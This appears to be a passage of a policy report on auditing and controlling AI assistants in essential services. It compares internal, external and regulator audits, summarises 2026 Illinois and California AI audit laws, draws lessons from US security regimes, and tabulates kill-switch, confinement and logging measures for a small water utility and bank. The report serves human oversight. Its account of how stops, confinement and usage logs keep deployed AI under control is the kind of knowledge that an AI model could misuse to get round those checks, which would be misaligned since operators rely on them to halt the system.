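Internal auditors know the site, cost less than external ones and can come back every month, but they work for the company they audit. If the head of the control room has influence over their budget, they need some courage to issue a verdict that shuts down his new system. The usual remedy is to have them report to the board. Nobody who built or runs the assistant should be on the audit team.

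An outside firm doesn't report to the operator's managers, but the operator pays it and can hire another firm next year. Some firms also sell advice and may hesitate to criticise a design they recommended. If the company that installed the assistant had also audited it, the company would have had to report its own forgotten connection.

A regulator has no fee to lose and can demand records, but it may lack staff. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research institute RAND, describes the US law on health records, HIPAA, which covers more than a million organisations. The number of HIPAA investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023 and was at one point 60, or one for every 16,000 or more organisations. Regulators also have a milder conflict of interest. Their inspectors often help companies interpret the rules, and an inspector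 who approved a plan last year may be slow to find fault with it.

An outside firm should do the grid operator's first audit and repeat the tests in person every year. Between those visits, the operator's internal audit team should check logs and drills. The regulator can then use its few inspectors for spot checks, including checks on the auditors.

### The audit laws of 2026

Three state laws passed in 2026 deal with AI audits, but none would require an audit of a finished deployment. The Illinois law, SB 315, goes furthest. Signed on 6 July, it applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year and publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. Penalties reach $1 million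 for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In July, DLA Piper (2026) called it the only US AI law with a third-party audit requirement.

The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to the materials she needs, but the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the developer restrict her notes and require her to read the materials on its premises.

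Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to demonstrate that their processes work. Such a demonstration would be the third kind of evidence the grid auditor wanted, but the audit's scope is narrow. Levi and colleagues describe an audit of the Act's obligations in general, whereas Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes an audit of its framework requirements, and the engrossed text supports the narrower reading. A framework is the developer's own published plan for preventing catastrophes, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The deadline for reporting incidents is in a different section, so the auditor might not check whether the developer met it. A grid operator can learn something about its provider's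 discipline from a clean report, but not whether the operator's own assistant stops.

SB 813, which California's governor signed on 9 September, creates a class of state-designated auditors called independent verification organisations. The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the scheme voluntary, and the law's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), confirms that nobody has to hire these auditors. The state has until 2028 to write the criteria. The incentive to hire an auditor is that an audit meeting a standard identified under the law will be relevant, though not decisive, if someone sues over harm from an AI system.

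AB 1405 regulates auditors. From 2029, only those on a state register may check the controls that a company needs to comply with state AI law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They may not audit their own work, which would rule out the grid operator's installer. They may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, was an employee of the client with material responsibility for the system, and nobody on the team may discuss employment with the client during the audit. Auditors must disclose in their reports anything in scope that they did not assess and any material gaps in the evidence, and they must keep their records for ten years. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead.

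An audit of the grid assistant against the operator's own baseline would probably fall outside AB 1405, but the operator can copy these rules into its contract with the auditor. The operator will have to judge the auditor's competence itself, since neither the criteria nor the register exists yet. DLA Piper reports that Virginia is studying a similar scheme, and that a draft federal bill would have the government license the organisations that audit large developers.

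### What makes security rules stick

Mitch and colleagues compared US security rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites, health records, payment cards, the power grid and government contractors. Rules worked less well when the body in charge, the requirements, the checking or the enforcement was weak.

Audits have found widespread failures where organisations had been trusted to assess themselves. For years, the health department relied mainly on organisations' own assessments of how well they protected patient records. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. The Defense Department let its contractors certify their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found that they did not consistently apply the required controls. Many contractors now need an outside assessment to win a contract. A kill-switch rule that relied on a signed form would probably leave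 similar failures undetected. The AI Kill Switch Act has the same weakness because it provides for an audit only after an emergency order.

Poor checking can also mislead. Some scanning tools used to test companies that handle payment cards missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. The grid operator's ten-minute drills were misleading in a similar way.

A nuclear plant cannot operate without a licence, and its regulator can threaten to withdraw it, a power few other regulators have. The regulator also directs inspections to plants whose reports show recurring problems, and publishes its enforcement actions. Oversight of chemical sites has weakened over time. The government left its cybersecurity guidance for those sites unchanged for more than a decade, and the law behind the whole programme expired in 2023, so nobody can enforce the programme now. The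 grid's standards, by contrast, were voluntary at first, but some companies did not follow them fully, and Congress made them enforceable in 2005.

Regulators in these schemes seldom used their heaviest penalties. They usually gave a company a repair plan and a deadline, as the auditor did with the grid operator.

Detailed rules are easier to follow and check, but people may complete the checklist without thinking. Flexible rules suit varied sites but need skilled inspectors. For AI in essential services, it seems best to combine the two by fixing the required result, such as no new proposals after a stop, and leaving the method open. Mitch and colleagues had too little public data on security performance to say which approach protects best, so their findings are better evidence about what makes companies comply than about what makes them secure.

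### What a small operator can do

Detailed security rules are hardest on small organisations. Mitch and colleagues report that small health-care providers struggled to complete the required risk assessments, and that some small firms gave up defence work because of the cost of compliance. But a failure at a small water utility can still cut off a town's water. The utility's duties should depend on the harm its AI could do, just as cloud companies that serve the US government face stricter rules when a breach would do more damage. A low-risk system can have a shorter inventory and fewer audits, but it still needs a working kill switch.

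Suppose a water utility with 12 employees rents an assistant that proposes when to run its pumps.

| Measure | What the utility can do itself | What it needs from the provider by contract |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Cancel the access key and run the pumps by hand | A number that reaches someone able to stop the service at any hour |
| Confinement | Give the assistant no route to the pump controls; allow only listed addresses | A list of every address the product contacts, with notice of changes |
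| Checking the model | Ask the same 30 questions every week and compare the answers | Fixed versions, notice of changes, and proof of a signature check at every start |
| Evidence | A one-page inventory and notes from a drill each quarter | Usage records for each key, and an outside auditor's report |

The usage records would have exposed the grid operator's scheduled job, and they cost the provider almost nothing, since it already counts requests for billing. The utility should also ask for a SOC 2 Type II auditor's report. SOC 2 is a common report on a technology company's controls. Type II covers how the controls worked over several months, while Type I covers only their design on a single date. The utility should check which services the report covers, because it may leave out the AI product.

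A small bank that rents a payment agent has a harder problem, because the supplier may run the agent, the gateway and the kill switch. The bank can still ask whoever runs its payment system to enforce a daily limit that the supplier cannot raise. If the limit is $200,000, the bank knows it can lose at most that much before staff check the account the next morning.

Large providers rarely rewrite a contract for a customer this size, but several utilities can negotiate together through their trade association and share the cost of one auditor who tests the product once for all of them. Each utility would still have to test its own stop mechanism and firewall. If the provider will not supply usage records, the utility can send the assistant's requests through a small program that counts them, although this will miss any request that takes another route. If the provider will not list the addresses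 its product contacts, the utility should buy a different product.
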